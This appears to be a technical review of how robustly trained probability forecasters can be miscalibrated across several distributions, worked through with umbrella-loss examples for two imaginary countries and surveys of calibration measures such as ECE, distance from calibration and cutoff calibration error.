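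Without features, the stated risk of a forecast that meets the conditions above always matches its training loss in the worst case, because that risk is the same every day and equals the forecast's IP score. A forecaster that can use features to distinguish between cases may understate even the loss it was trained for.

### Two countries with different weather

Fröhlich and Williamson show this with two imaginary countries.

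| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Cloudy days | 40% | 90% |
| Chance of rain on a cloudy day | 95% | 85% |
| Chance of rain on a sunny day | 5% | 15% |

The forecaster observes the sky but not the country, and $c=0.1$. A person who knew they were in A would carry an umbrella only on cloudy days and lose an average of $0.4\times0.05\times0.1+0.6\times0.05\times0.9=0.029$ a day. In B, even a sunny day has a 15% chance of rain, which is above $c$, so a person who knew they were in B would carry an umbrella every day and lose an average of 0.022 a day.

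A is the harder of the two, and harder than any mixture of them. If A has a share $w$ of the mixture, the lowest achievable loss is $0.022+0.037w$ for $w$ up to $1/7$, where people should carry an umbrella every day, and $0.027+0.002w$ for larger $w$, where they should carry one only on cloudy days. Both expressions increase with $w$, so the loss is highest at $w=1$. The best robust forecast is therefore A's own, 95% on cloudy days and 5% on sunny ones.

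It achieves what robust training promises. People who follow it lose 0.029 a day in A and 0.027 in B, and no other forecast has a lower worst case. The trouble lies in the stated risks, which are $0.1\times0.05=0.005$ on cloudy days and $0.9\times0.05=0.045$ on sunny days. In A they average 0.029, exactly the actual loss. In B, where most days are cloudy, they average

$$0.9\times0.005+0.1\times0.045=0.009.$$

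The actual loss in B is 0.027, so the calibration gap is 0.018. (Fröhlich and Williamson report 0.011, but their stated inputs give 0.018. Both gaps are positive, so their conclusion stands.) Anyone in B who budgeted using the forecasts would set aside a third of what they need.

The figure of 0.029 is still a correct limit for both countries, and a person who budgeted that much every day would be safe. But the forecasts give a different risk for each kind of day, and in B both forecasts are too low by a factor of three.

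On sunny days, widening the forecast can't raise its implied risk while keeping the same umbrella policy. Carrying an umbrella never leads to a loss above 0.1, so no forecast, whether a number or an interval, can imply a risk above 0.1. People in B who leave their umbrellas at home on sunny days lose 0.135. Every forecast that leads to the best policy therefore understates the risk for these people.

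The GBR forecast avoids this by changing the policy. It is "85% to 95%" on cloudy days and "5% to 15%" on sunny ones, and a person who follows it carries an umbrella every day. Its stated risks are high enough in both countries, with a gap of −0.001. But people in A lose 0.059 a day, twice as much as with the best robust forecast.

With one distribution, a forecaster doesn't have to choose between good recommendations and accurate stated risks, because the conditional probability leads to the lowest expected loss and also gives the correct value for that loss. Fröhlich and Williamson see the conflict under several distributions as evidence that these were always separate goals that happen to coincide when there is only one, rather than as a defect in their theory.

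### How the training loss determines the hardest mixture

Engineers usually train on the log-loss rather than the umbrella loss, and this reverses the result for the two countries. A person who knows which country they are in has an expected log-loss of 0.199 in A and 0.423 in B, so B is the harder one. B's forecast has an expected log-loss of only 0.249 in A, so its worst is the 0.423 in B, where no forecast can do better. The robust forecast under the log-loss is therefore B's, 85% on cloudy days and 15% on sunny ones. The Brier score leads to the same forecast.

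At $c=0.1$, people who follow the robustly trained forecaster carry an umbrella every day. Robust training on the log-loss has doubled the worst expected loss for this decision, from 0.029 to 0.059. Under the log-loss, a chance of 85% is as uncertain as one of 15%, and both are more uncertain than 5% or 95%, so B looks harder on every kind of day. For the umbrella decision, an 85% chance of rain is an easy case. The difficult cases are near 10%, and A has six times as many sunny days as B.

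With one distribution, an engineer can train on any strictly proper score and let users choose their own $c$ afterwards, but this is no longer safe with several distributions. Fröhlich and Williamson point out that no single score is best for every later decision in robust training, which undermines proposals in the fairness literature to keep prediction and decision strictly separate.

If the engineer knows $c$, a better training loss is available. The cost-sensitive loss is unsuitable because it jumps when a forecast crosses $c$, and training programs need a loss that changes smoothly. Fröhlich and Williamson use an asymmetric version of the Brier score that Robert Winkler proposed in 1994. Its entropy for a chance $p$ is

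$$1-\Big(\frac{p-c}{1-c}\Big)^2\ \text{ if } p\ge c,\qquad 1-\Big(\frac{p-c}{c}\Big)^2\ \text{ if } p<c,$$

which peaks at $p=c$, like that of the umbrella loss. With $c=0.1$, A's forecast has an expected score of 0.493 in A and 0.461 in B, so A is again the hardest case and the robust forecast is again A's. In Fröhlich and Williamson's experiments, too, the forecaster trained for a given $c$ usually had the lowest IP score at that $c$ on the training data.

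But a better score does not bring better calibration. The average risk in B's forecast is 0.057 in A, where the actual loss is 0.059, a gap of only 0.002. When the engineer switches to the asymmetric loss, the worst-case loss halves but the calibration gap grows ninefold.

### Unequal errors across distributions

Verma, Fischer and Nalisnick (2024) reached similar conclusions at about the same time in *On Calibration in Multi-Distribution Learning*. Multi-distribution learning means training one forecaster to do well on every distribution in a set, and it includes group DRO. They consider only forecasts that are single probabilities. They use the ordinary definition of calibration and check it separately under each distribution, so overstated probabilities count as errors too.

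They start from a standard way to split a proper score into two parts. For a forecaster $h$ and a distribution $Q$, write $q_h$ for the frequency of the event under $Q$ among cases with the same forecast. For the Brier score,

$$\mathbb E_Q\big[(h(X)-Y)^2\big]=\underbrace{\mathbb E_Q\big[(h(X)-q_h)^2\big]}_{\text{calibration error}}+\underbrace{\mathbb E_Q\big[q_h(1-q_h)\big]}_{\text{refinement error}}.$$

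The refinement error is low when the forecasts separate cases where the event is likely from cases where it is not.

Let $Q^*$ be the hardest distribution and $h^*$ its conditional probability. By the minimax result, the expected score of $h^*$ under any $Q$ is at most $H(Q^*\mid X)$. The refinement error is at least $H(Q\mid X)$, because a forecast can't carry more information than the features behind it. Subtracting one from the other gives

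$$\text{calibration error of } h^* \text{ under } Q\ \le\ H(Q^*\mid X)-H(Q\mid X).$$

The limit is zero for the hardest distribution and largest for the easiest one, so the people whose outcomes are easiest to predict have the weakest guarantee. Verma and colleagues give the example of several hospitals that train one model together. The same predicted risk may correspond to different actual risks in different hospitals, so a doctor who uses one threshold everywhere would treat patients unequally.

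An upper limit can't show that any hospital's error is large, and Verma and colleagues acknowledge that they have no informative lower limit. For the two countries, the Brier entropies are 0.1275 in B and 0.0475 in A, so the upper limit on the calibration error in A is 0.08. The actual error is 0.01, because each forecast is wrong by ten percentage points. The error can also be zero when the limit is not. Suppose that both countries had a 90% chance of rain under cloud and 50% under a clear sky, and differed only in how often it is cloudy. The limit would still be 0.08, but the same forecasts would be perfectly calibrated in both. The error depends on whether cases with the same features have different chances in different places. Verma and colleagues allow for such exceptions, but they report no experiments, so their paper doesn't establish how large the errors are in practice.

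They also describe a "fundamental calibration-refinement trade-off". If the expected score of $h^*$ under $Q$ is fixed, a lower refinement error arithmetically requires a higher calibration error. But the score need not stay fixed when the forecasts change. In country A, B's forecasts have the lowest possible refinement error because they separate cloudy days from sunny days perfectly. Changing 85% to 95% and 15% to 5% would remove the calibration error in A without changing the refinement error, but the new numbers would be wrong in B. The conflict is between the two countries, and a forecaster for either country alone could have both low calibration error and low refinement error.

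Their last result, for users with their own costs, is that the worst-case guarantee carries over from the training loss to another loss if the same distribution is the hardest for both. For A and B, the log-loss and the umbrella loss have different hardest distributions, which is why the forecaster trained on the log-loss did so badly at $c=0.1$.

### Whether the worst-case criterion is to blame

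One could object that this miscalibration is specific to minimising the worst case. Grünwald and Dawid themselves warn that minimax methods have problems, and a less pessimistic criterion might give forecasts that are both robust and calibrated.

An engineer could instead train for the average case by pooling equal amounts of data from A and B and training on the log-loss. This gives forecasts of about 88% on cloudy days and 6% on sunny days. The table compares this forecaster with the others at $c=0.1$.

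| Forecaster | Actual loss in A | Stated risk in A | Actual loss in B | Stated risk in B | Calibration gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust, umbrella loss | 0.029 | 0.029 | 0.027 | 0.009 | +0.018 |
| Robust, log-loss | 0.059 | 0.057 | 0.022 | 0.022 | +0.002 |
| Pooled, log-loss | 0.029 | 0.039 | 0.027 | 0.017 | +0.010 |
| GBR forecast | 0.059 | 0.063 | 0.022 | 0.023 | −0.001 |

The pooled forecaster matches the best robust one on worst-case loss and has a smaller calibration gap. This supports the objection, since the worst-case criterion fits the forecasts entirely to A and makes the error in B larger than necessary. But the pooled forecaster still understates the loss in B by 0.010. It is calibrated only for an equal mixture of the two countries, which doesn't help a person who lives in one of them.

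A second alternative is to minimise the worst excess loss, which is the loss beyond what someone who knew the distribution would incur. Grünwald and Dawid consider this more natural than the loss itself in many statistical problems, because it leaves out the loss that nobody could avoid. Carrying an umbrella only on cloudy days has an excess loss of 0 in A and 0.005 in B, while carrying it every day has an excess loss of 0.030 in A and 0 in B. The first policy again has the smaller worst case, and any forecast that leads to it gives too low a risk for sunny days in B.

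Changing the criterion does not remove the conflict, but changing the set of distributions can, even under the same criterion. *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities* (Grünwald and Halpern, 2014) compares two games against a bookie who picks the distribution. In one game the bookie picks before anyone sees the features, and in the other afterwards. A bookie who picks first must choose country A or B for cloudy and sunny days alike, so people can accept a high loss on B's sunny days because B has few of them. A bookie who picks after seeing a clear sky can choose whichever country is worse for the chosen action, so the best response is to carry an umbrella. The policy that was best before anyone saw the sky is then no longer best on a sunny day. Grünwald and Halpern call this "time inconsistency", and it can't arise with one distribution.

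It also disappears if the set is "rectangular". Roughly, a set is rectangular if combining one member's feature frequencies with conditional probabilities from any of the members, chosen separately for each value of the features, always gives a distribution in the set. Grünwald and Halpern prove that for such sets, if every observation is possible, conditioning every distribution, as the GBR does, is also the best policy in the first game. If the set is also convex, conditioning is calibrated under their definition, and no calibrated rule gives narrower sets.

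The set containing only A and B is not rectangular. Making it rectangular would require adding other countries, including one with A's share of sunny days and B's chance of rain on those days. The worst expected loss would then be 0.087 for leaving umbrellas at home on sunny days and 0.063 for carrying one every day. The GBR forecast would have the best IP score and a calibration gap of exactly zero.

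The worst-case criterion therefore doesn't cause the conflict between score and calibration by itself. The conflict also depends on which combinations of circumstances the set leaves out. But this isn't a reason to add the missing combinations. If A and B are the only countries that exist, the extra ones are imaginary, and guarding against them would raise the daily loss in A from 0.029 to 0.059. Adding them also wouldn't help a forecaster who must state a single number. The chance of rain on sunny days would again range from 5% to 15%, and with $c=0.1$ any single number would understate the risk, as in the earlier umbrella example.

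### Possible remedies

The simplest remedy is to give the forecaster a label showing which distribution each case comes from. Verma and colleagues suggest correcting the forecasts separately for each group, for example by temperature scaling, which divides a forecast's log-odds by a fitted constant. In country A, a constant of about 0.59 turns B's 85% into 95% and its 15% into 5%, so the correction is exact. But this method requires data from each group and a group label for every new case, which may be missing after training.

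In *Learning with Multi-Group Guarantees for Clusterable Subpopulations*, Dai et al. (2025) study unlabelled groups and prove that guaranteeing calibration for every group can be easier than identifying the groups. Their error grows with the square root of the number of predictions $T$, even when the groups overlap. Identifying the groups first and then making predictions for each gives an error that grows as $T^{2/3}$, and it requires the groups to be clearly separate. Their method may help when the features give some indication of the group, but it would not help a forecaster who sees only the sky, because a sunny day in A looks the same as one in B and no single number is right for both.

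When the set of distributions expresses ignorance about one true distribution, the engineer can also choose how large to make the set. Verma and colleagues propose measuring its size with a distance $d$ for which the entropies of two distributions differ by at most a constant $\kappa$ times the distance between them. If every member of the set is within $\varepsilon$ of the training distribution, the entropies of any two members differ by at most $2\kappa\varepsilon$, so the calibration error is at most $2\kappa\varepsilon$ under every member.

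One suggestion is to use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a common measure of how far apart two distributions are, with the log-loss, but this does not work as described. Between a 30% and a 31% chance of rain, the entropy changes by about 35 times the divergence. Between 30% and 30.1%, it changes by about 355 times the divergence. The ratio keeps growing as the chances get closer, so no constant multiple of the divergence can bound the change in entropy. Total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event, does work. For a loss between 0 and 1, the entropy never changes by more than that distance. A smaller set of distributions gives a better calibration guarantee but less robustness, because it protects against fewer possibilities. An engineer cannot shrink the set when it consists of real groups, such as states or hospitals,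 because the distance between them depends on the people in them.

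## Why calibration cannot be checked on the true distribution

The calibration gaps for countries A and B came from a table of known chances. No such table exists for the fifty states, so an evaluator has to work from records of whether people had jobs. The evaluator therefore doesn't know the distributions, though more records reduce this ignorance. Most forecast values also occur only once in the records. More records help less with this problem, but evaluators can avoid it by choosing a suitable measure of calibration. Finally, people disagree about whether a "true distribution" exists. Statistics can't settle this disagreement, though it matters less for averages over groups than for the probabilities of individuals.

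### Samples in place of distributions

Fröhlich and Williamson evaluate every forecaster on the training and test data models, and the reason they give is that they have no access to the underlying set of distributions. For a group $g$ with $n_g$ test records, the estimate of actual loss minus stated risk is a plain average,

$$\frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i=1}^{n_g}\big[\ell(a^*(x_i),y_i)-r(x_i)\big],$$

and the estimated calibration gap is the largest of these averages. The evaluator can work out every term from the forecasts and the outcomes.

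If the records are random draws from the group, the error of the average shrinks with the square root of the number of records. With $c=0.5$ and roughly accurate forecasts, the difference between loss and stated risk has a standard deviation of at most about 0.25. The standard error would then be at most 0.0005 with all 302,640 California records and 0.004 with all 4,552 Wyoming records. In practice it is somewhat higher, because some of the records are used for training. For this kind of average, not knowing the distribution only makes the estimate less precise.

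The theorem about the GBR forecast applies to the exact conditional probabilities, which nobody has. In their experiments, Fröhlich and Williamson fit a logistic regression to each state's training data and use the fifty resulting probabilities as the set. Because these fits contain errors, the theorem doesn't guarantee that the resulting GBR forecast is calibrated, and Fröhlich and Williamson have to test it as they do the other forecasts.

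### Binning and expected calibration error

Ordinary calibration is harder to estimate, because it depends on how often the event occurs among cases with the same forecast. A logistic regression on age, education and a dozen other features gives almost everyone a different forecast. If only one person in the test set has a forecast of 31.72%, the observed frequency at that value is either 0 or 1.

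The most common measure in machine learning is the expected calibration error, or ECE, which is the average distance between a forecast and the frequency that goes with it:

$$\text{ECE}(f)=\mathbb E\,\big|\,\mathbb E[Y\mid f(X)]-f(X)\,\big|.$$

To estimate it, evaluators usually sort the forecasts into bins, such as 0–10% and 10–20%, and treat all forecasts in a bin as equal. With $n$ records in all and $n_m$ in bin $m$, the estimate is

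$$\widehat{\text{ECE}}=\sum_m\frac{n_m}{n}\,\big|\bar y_m-\bar q_m\big|,$$

where $\bar y_m$ is the frequency of the event in the bin and $\bar q_m$ is the average forecast.

Suppose a forecaster gives the chance of rain on ten days as 5%, 15%, 25% and so on up to 95%, and it rains on the days with forecasts of 25%, 55%, 75%, 85% and 95%. The estimate of calibration error depends heavily on the width of the bins used to group the forecasts.

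| Bin width | Number of bins | Estimated ECE |
|---|---|---|
| 100 points | 1 | 0 |
| 50 points | 2 | 0.05 |
| 20 points | 5 | 0.12 |
| 10 points | 10 | 0.33 |

With ten bins, each day has its own bin, and the estimate is the average distance between each day's forecast and its outcome, which is 0 or 1. For a perfectly calibrated forecast of $p$, that distance is $2p(1-p)$ on average. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who stated the same ten values would therefore have an expected estimate of 0.335, so the 0.33 in the table is not evidence of miscalibration. Recording more days doesn't help if the evaluator also narrows the bins until each holds one day.

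Wide bins make the estimate too low instead. Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues (2025), in *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?*, describe an event that happens in 75% of cases and a forecaster who states slightly less than 75% when it will happen and slightly more when it won't. If the event is rain, the forecaster might say 74% before every rainy day and 76% before every dry day. It always rains after the first forecast and never after the second, so the ECE is 0.385. But a bin from 70% to 80% contains both forecasts, with an average forecast of 74.5% and a rain frequency of 75%, so the binned estimate is 0.005.

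Ferrer and Ramos point out that the binned frequencies are a model, which can overfit the test data or fit them too crudely. They propose measuring calibration error by fitting a correction to the forecasts on one set of records and testing how much it improves a proper score on another. Overfitting can't systematically inflate this "calibration loss", because a correction that fits only the first set won't help on the second. On average, no correction can improve the Brier score by more than the calibration error, so a large improvement is good evidence of miscalibration. A small improvement could mean either that the forecasts are well calibrated or that the correction is poor.

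### Which measures a sample can test

Rossellini and colleagues prove that no estimator can solve the binning problem unless the forecaster uses a limited number of values. They call a measure testable if an evaluator can check from a finite sample, without assumptions about the distribution, whether a forecaster's error is below some limit.

Suppose a perfectly calibrated forecaster makes forecasts that are spread evenly between 0 and 1. We draw a billion days from the distribution, write each day's forecast and outcome on a card, and treat the pile of cards as a new distribution. In the pile, each forecast value belongs to one card with one outcome, so the ECE is the average distance between forecast and outcome, which is about 1/3. If an evaluator draws 1,000 cards, returning each one to the pile, the chance of drawing any card twice is only about 0.0005. If no card repeats, the sample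 looks exactly like 1,000 fresh days. Any test that accepts the forecaster on real days will therefore almost always accept it on the pile, where its ECE is far from zero.

The example fails if the forecaster rounds to the nearest 10%. Millions of cards then share each value, and the frequency of rain among them is close to the forecast. The theorem therefore exempts piecewise constant forecasters, which give the same value to whole ranges of cases. It states that if a training method using $n$ records guarantees a low ECE for every distribution, then with high probability it produces a forecaster that gives most cases one of at most about $n^2$ values. This assumes that the outcomes are uncertain enough given the features. The bound of $n^2$ fits the example, because a sample of $n$ cards is likely to contain repeats only if the pile has at most about $n^2$ cards.

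The result rules out an assumption-free ECE guarantee for logistic regression, and for corrections such as temperature scaling that keep different forecasts different. An evaluator can still assume, for example, that the frequency of rain rises by between zero and two points for each extra percentage point in the forecast. Bins five points wide can then hide at most 2.5 points of error. This assumption may be reasonable for weather, but a sample can't confirm it, because the pile of cards violates it and gives the same samples.

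Two other measures are testable for any forecaster. Błasiok and colleagues proposed the distance from calibration in 2023. It is the smallest average change that would turn the forecasts into perfectly calibrated ones:

$$\text{dCE}(f)=\inf_{g\text{ calibrated}}\mathbb E\,|g(X)-f(X)|.$$

The forecaster who states 74% and 76% has a distance to calibration of at most 0.01, because stating 75% every day would be perfectly calibrated. This distance can be estimated from a sample because small changes in the forecasts hardly affect it. It is near zero exactly when the errors $Y-f(X)$ average to nearly zero under every weighting that changes gradually with the forecast. Such a weighting gives neighbouring forecasts nearly the same weight, so their outcomes can be pooled. Rossellini and colleagues cite a proof that the estimation error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$.

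A small distance does not ensure good decisions. With $c=0.75$, a person who follows the forecasts of 74% and 76% carries an umbrella only on dry days and has an average loss of 0.375. Carrying it only on 74% days would reduce the loss to zero.

Rossellini and colleagues therefore propose the cutoff calibration error, which takes the worst range of forecasts:

$$\Delta_{\text{cut}}(f)=\sup_{\text{intervals }I}\Big|\,\mathbb E\big[(Y-f(X))\,\mathbf 1_{\{f(X)\in I\}}\big]\Big|.$$

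The motivation for the cutoff error is that a doctor rarely needs to distinguish a 73% risk from a 74% risk but does need to know which patients are above a threshold for treatment. The evaluator doesn't have to choose a bin width. On the ten days in the table, the worst interval runs from 35% to 65%. Its four forecasts add up to two expected rainy days, but it rained on only one, so the estimate is $1/10=0.10$. For the forecasts of 74% and 76%, the cutoff error is 0.195, so it detects the problem that the distance from calibration misses.

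It is testable because there are few intervals. If we sort $n$ records by forecast, an interval can pick out about $n^2/2$ different subsets, compared with $2^n$ subsets in all. For each interval, the sample average is likely to be close to the true one, and there are too few intervals for chance to produce a large error in any of them. Rossellini and colleagues prove that with probability at least $1-\delta$, the estimate from $n$ records is wrong by at most

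$$\frac{20+\sqrt{2\ln(1/\delta)}}{\sqrt n}.$$

This guarantee is weak for small samples. An evaluator needs about 200,000 records to be 95% sure that the error is below 0.05. The usual error is much smaller than the guaranteed bound. With 4,552 records, chance alone gives a calibrated forecaster an estimated calibration error of about 0.01.

The cutoff error also limits how far the average loss can exceed the stated risk. For ordinary forecasts and the umbrella decision, the loss minus the stated risk is $c(q-Y)$ for people with umbrellas and $(1-c)(Y-q)$ for people without. Each group's forecasts all lie on one side of $c$, so they form an interval. The overall calibration gap under one distribution is therefore at most $c\,\Delta_{\text{cut}}+(1-c)\,\Delta_{\text{cut}}=\Delta_{\text{cut}}$, whatever the value of $c$. If the cutoff error is at most 0.02 in every state, no user of the forecasts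 will lose more than 0.02 above the stated risk on average in any state, even if the evaluator doesn't know their costs. An evaluator who does know $c$ needs to check only two intervals.

*Calibration Tests Beyond Classification* (Widmann, Zachariah and Lindsten, 2022) avoids bins in another way. It compares the actual pairs of forecast and outcome with artificial pairs, in which the outcome is drawn at random from the forecast. The two kinds of pairs have the same distribution exactly when the forecaster is calibrated. For a yes-or-no event, this amounts to multiplying the errors of every two cases, giving the product more weight when their forecasts are similar, and averaging the results. If the forecaster is calibrated, the products average to zero.

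Their method also works for forecasts of quantities. In one example, a linear regression looked well calibrated by a common check on its predicted quantiles, but their test rejected calibration at the 5% level with only 50 validation records. Such a test can give strong evidence against a forecaster, but a forecaster that passes may still have a large ECE, because the pile of cards would also pass.

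### Calibration for each individual

A patient given an 8% forecast of heart disease may want to know whether it is right for patients exactly like them, not just on average over everyone given that forecast. Zhao, Ma and Ermon (2020) proved in *Individual Calibration with Randomized Forecasting* that no test on a finite sample can confirm this for a deterministic forecaster, which always gives the same forecast for the same features.

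Each forecast here is a whole distribution over a quantity such as income. Write $u$ for the share of that distribution that lies below the actual outcome. If the forecast is right, $u$ is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. A forecaster is individually calibrated if this holds separately for every value of the features. A deterministic forecaster can achieve this only by stating the exact conditional distribution. The error for a case is the area between the cumulative distribution of $u$ and that of the uniform distribution on $[0,1]$.

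The proposition assumes that no single combination of features has positive probability, so no two people in the sample have exactly the same features. For any test that accepts the forecaster with some probability, there is another distribution under which the test accepts at least as often, even though the forecaster's error is at least 1/4 for practically everyone.

We can construct such a distribution much like the pile of cards. For every possible combination of features, draw one outcome in advance and keep it fixed. Since each combination occurs at most once in a sample, the evaluator can't tell the difference. But each person now has only one possible outcome, so $u$ is a single number, and the error is

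$$\frac{u^2}{2}+\frac{(1-u)^2}{2}\ \ge\ \frac14.$$

Rounding the forecasts makes ECE testable, but it doesn't help here because the condition concerns people with the same features, not the same forecast. An evaluator also can't test calibration on every sufficiently large group at once, because when outcomes are fixed in advance, the people whose income is above the middle of their forecast form a large group whose forecasts are all too low. An evaluator can test groups chosen in advance, such as men and women or age bands.

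In theory, the GBR forecast is calibrated for every combination of features. But with a dozen features, most combinations occur once or never in the test data, so evaluators can check only coarser groups. Fröhlich and Williamson check two groups, each made up of people who receive the same recommendation.

Zhao and colleagues show that forecasters can get around the result by using random numbers. Such a forecaster might give the same patient a forecast that is too high on one draw and too low on the next, so it doesn't misjudge any group systematically. A condition that can be verified on a finite sample ensures individual calibration in this sense. In their simulation of a bank whose customers exploit its mistakes, training for this property reduced the bank's losses. But the property disappears if someone averages the random forecasts into one, so it doesn't give the patient a reliable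 personal probability.

### Whether there is a true distribution

The argument so far assumes that the true distribution exists but is hidden. Ferrer and Ramos call the true distribution "an ill-defined concept" and prefer to speak of a reference distribution. They follow the physicist Edwin Jaynes in speaking of distributions "for" data and not "of" data, because a distribution depends on people's assumptions as well as on the data. A forecaster can be calibrated against one reference distribution and miscalibrated against another, and every forecaster is perfectly calibrated against its own model. On this account, the four bin widths in the table give four different reference distributions, and we can compare them only by how well they predict new days, because it makes no sense to ask which is closest to the truth.

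Fröhlich and Williamson are similarly cautious about their sets of distributions, since they think every data model has a subjective side. In *Data Models With Two Manifestations of Imprecision*, they discuss how to estimate the set from data. They report a negative result for the irregularity of long-run averages, but argue that it doesn't warrant pessimism. Some difficulty is unavoidable, because any finite weather record is compatible both with a frequency that eventually settles and with one that keeps drifting.

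Hidden differences between cases raise the same problem. Suppose a fair coin decides each day whether the weather comes from a town with a 5% chance of rain or one with a 15% chance, and nobody records the town. The resulting sequence has exactly the same distribution as independent days with a 10% chance of rain, so a model with one distribution and a model with two fit the data equally well. But with $c=0.2$, a forecaster who states 10% every day has a gap of zero under the first model and, as in the earlier example of two such towns, a gap of 0.04 under the second. No amount of rainfall data would show which model is right, although a record of the towns would.

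Survey sampling offers a reply to this scepticism. In 2018, Ohio had a definite list of residents, each with or without a job. If we draw names from the list at random, the distribution of the draws is a fact about the list, and the randomness comes from the drawing, not from a theory about employment. Ferrer and Ramos partly concede this by allowing that one could regard a dataset as a sample from a true distribution, but they object that nobody will ever know that distribution. This is a weaker objection than saying the distribution is ill-defined, and it is the only one of the two that applies to a population with a list.

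The reply works for the average loss in Ohio, the frequency of employment among people with forecasts above 80%, and the cutoff calibration error, because these are definite numbers that a random sample can estimate. It does not extend to individuals. Each resident on the list either has a job or doesn't, so a person whose features are unique has a conditional probability of employment of 0 or 1. A forecast of 80% for that person makes sense only within a model that treats them as one of many similar people.

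The list has the same problem as the pile of cards. If no two residents have the same forecast, the exact ECE on the list is the average distance between forecasts and outcomes, which is large even for an excellent forecaster. Defining the population gives the true ECE a definite value, but that value is useless as a measure of calibration. The coarser measures are better here because they have a clear meaning and can be estimated from a sample.

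For many uses, there is no list of future cases to sample from. Patients who will receive a forecast next year, for example, are not yet on any register, so we can treat a test set as representative of them only by assuming that they will resemble past patients. In such cases, Ferrer and Ramos are right that the reference distribution depends on an assumption.

### Choosing the groups

An evaluator who uses a set of distributions must also decide which groups to include. Besides the fifty states, Fröhlich and Williamson use two age groups, divided at 60, for heart disease and two gender groups for a task about earrings in celebrity photographs. None of these choices follows from the data. Dividing patients at 50 would give two different distributions and probably a different calibration gap.

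For a fixed forecaster, merging groups never raises the gap, because the result for a merged group is a weighted average of the results for its parts. Suppose the average loss exceeds the stated risk by 0.04 in one state and equals it in another state of the same size. The gap is 0.04 if the states are separate groups and 0.02 if they are merged. An evaluator could therefore improve a bad result by choosing broader groups.

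Finer groups are not always better, though. If each person is a group and $c=0.5$, someone who had a 10% forecast of having a job and turned out to have one counts as a loss of 0.5 against a stated risk of 0.05. The gap is then at least 0.45, and almost any forecaster would do this badly. Groups have to be broad enough for an average to be informative and narrow enough to separate people whose risks differ. Evaluators also need a group label for every test record, which may not be available for the target population.

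The gap is a maximum, so a single group can determine it, possibly the one with the least data. The standard error for Wyoming is about eight times that for California, and taking the largest of fifty noisy averages tends to bias the estimate upwards. The problem is worse for groups of records with the same recommendation. If one such group contains only 5% of the Wyoming records, it has about 228 people, and the standard error of its average can reach 0.017.

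Small groups also weaken the guarantee for the cutoff error. At 95% confidence, the margin is 0.04 with all the California records but 0.33 with all the Wyoming ones. For a guarantee that covers all fifty states at once, the evaluator can require 99.9% confidence in each, which raises the Wyoming margin to 0.35. Even an estimate of zero for Wyoming would not rule out a serious error. Merging Wyoming with its neighbours would narrow the margin, but the error could be small for the merged region and still large in Wyoming.

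## How estimates from training data and test data differ

An evaluator with both training and test records can estimate a forecaster's calibration gap from each sample, and the two estimates usually differ. The difference is the sum of three parts.

### Three sources of disagreement

Write $G$ for the calibration gap of one fixed forecaster. Let $\hat{\mathcal P}$ be the training sample and $\mathcal P$ the populations behind it, one per group, and let $\hat{\mathcal P}'$ and $\mathcal P'$ be the same for the test data. Then

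$$G(\hat{\mathcal P}')-G(\hat{\mathcal P})=\underbrace{G(\hat{\mathcal P}')-G(\mathcal P')}_{\text{test sampling error}}+\underbrace{G(\mathcal P')-G(\mathcal P)}_{\text{difference between populations}}+\underbrace{G(\mathcal P)-G(\hat{\mathcal P})}_{\text{error from reusing training data}}.$$

This equation always holds because the population terms cancel. The evaluator can compute only the left side, so a difference of 0.03 could come entirely from any one of the three terms on the right.

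The test sampling error depends mainly on the number of test records and how they are divided among the groups. The difference between populations is distribution shift, which is zero when the training and test records come from a random split of one set. The last term would be ordinary sampling error if the forecaster had existed before the training records were collected. For a trained forecaster it is usually positive, because training fits the forecaster to those particular records. The first and last terms add up to the sampling gap.

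Some studies split their data by time rather than at random. In *Distributional (Single) Index Models*, Henzi, Kleger and Ziegel (2020) forecast how long patients stay in 18 Swiss intensive care units, and they held out the most recent 20% of admissions in each unit. This imitates real use, where people apply a forecaster to later patients. But if the forecasts do worse on the held-out patients, all three terms may have contributed.

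### Judging a forecaster on its own training data

Suppose it rains on half of all days whatever the sky looks like. A forecaster sorts skies into many types, has ten training days of each type, and states the frequency of rain among those ten days. With $c=0.5$, the average loss on the training days equals the stated risk for every type of sky, so the calibration gap is zero.

The forecasts still understate the average loss on new days. In ten fair coin tosses, the rarer side comes up only 3.77 times on average. The average stated risk is therefore $0.5\times0.377=0.188$, while the loss on a new day is 0.25 whichever action people take. This gap of 0.062 cannot be detected from the training data. With 1,000 training days of each type, it would shrink to 0.006.

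Some methods guarantee perfect calibration on the training data. Henzi and colleagues order patients by how long they are likely to stay, then estimate the chance of leaving within any given time, requiring that this chance never rises as the expected stay gets longer. Among the training patients with an 80% forecast of leaving within three days, exactly 80% did so, and the same is true of every other forecast and time limit. A hospital would therefore learn nothing about future patients from a reliability check on the training patients.

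To limit overfitting, the method uses one part of the training data to order the patients and another to estimate the probabilities. With more than 10,000 admissions per unit, using the same records for both steps changed the average score of about 1.40 by only 0.01, although averaging over 100 random splits did better in 17 of the 18 units.

Logistic regression has a weaker version of the same property. It adds up weighted features to get $z=\beta_0+\beta_1x_1+\beta_2x_2+\cdots$, converts the total to a probability $q=1/(1+e^{-z})$, and chooses the weights that minimise the average log-loss. When $z$ increases slightly, the log-loss of a case changes at the rate $q-y$. The intercept $\beta_0$ raises $z$ by the same amount in every case. At the minimum, a small change in the intercept can't reduce the total loss, so

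$$\sum_i(q_i-y_i)=0.$$

If 60% of the people in the pooled training records have jobs, the average forecast across those records is therefore exactly 60%. The same argument for another weight $\beta_j$ gives $\sum_i(q_i-y_i)x_{ij}=0$. If sex is one of the features, the average forecast equals the share with jobs both among women and among men.

The average forecast and the average outcome need not match within each state. Suppose two states have the same number of records and each has an average forecast of 70%, but 75% of people have jobs in one state and 65% in the other. The pooled averages match. With $c=0.5$ and every forecast above 50%, people in the second state lose $0.5\times0.05=0.025$ more than the forecasts imply, so the calibration gap on the training data is 0.025. A separate feature for each state would make the averages match in both, but the forecaster would then need to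 know the state of every new case. Group DRO with the log-loss matches the averages only in the mixture of states whose loss it ends up minimising. The GBR forecast contains one regression per state, and each matches the average in its own state.

Matching averages also show how overfitting leads to understated losses. The errors add up to zero, so if the forecasts are too high among people predicted to have jobs, they must be too low by the same total among everyone else. If $A$ is this total divided by the number of cases, the first group contributes $cA$ to the actual loss minus the stated risk, and the second contributes $(1-c)A$. Overall, the actual loss exceeds the stated risk by $A$.

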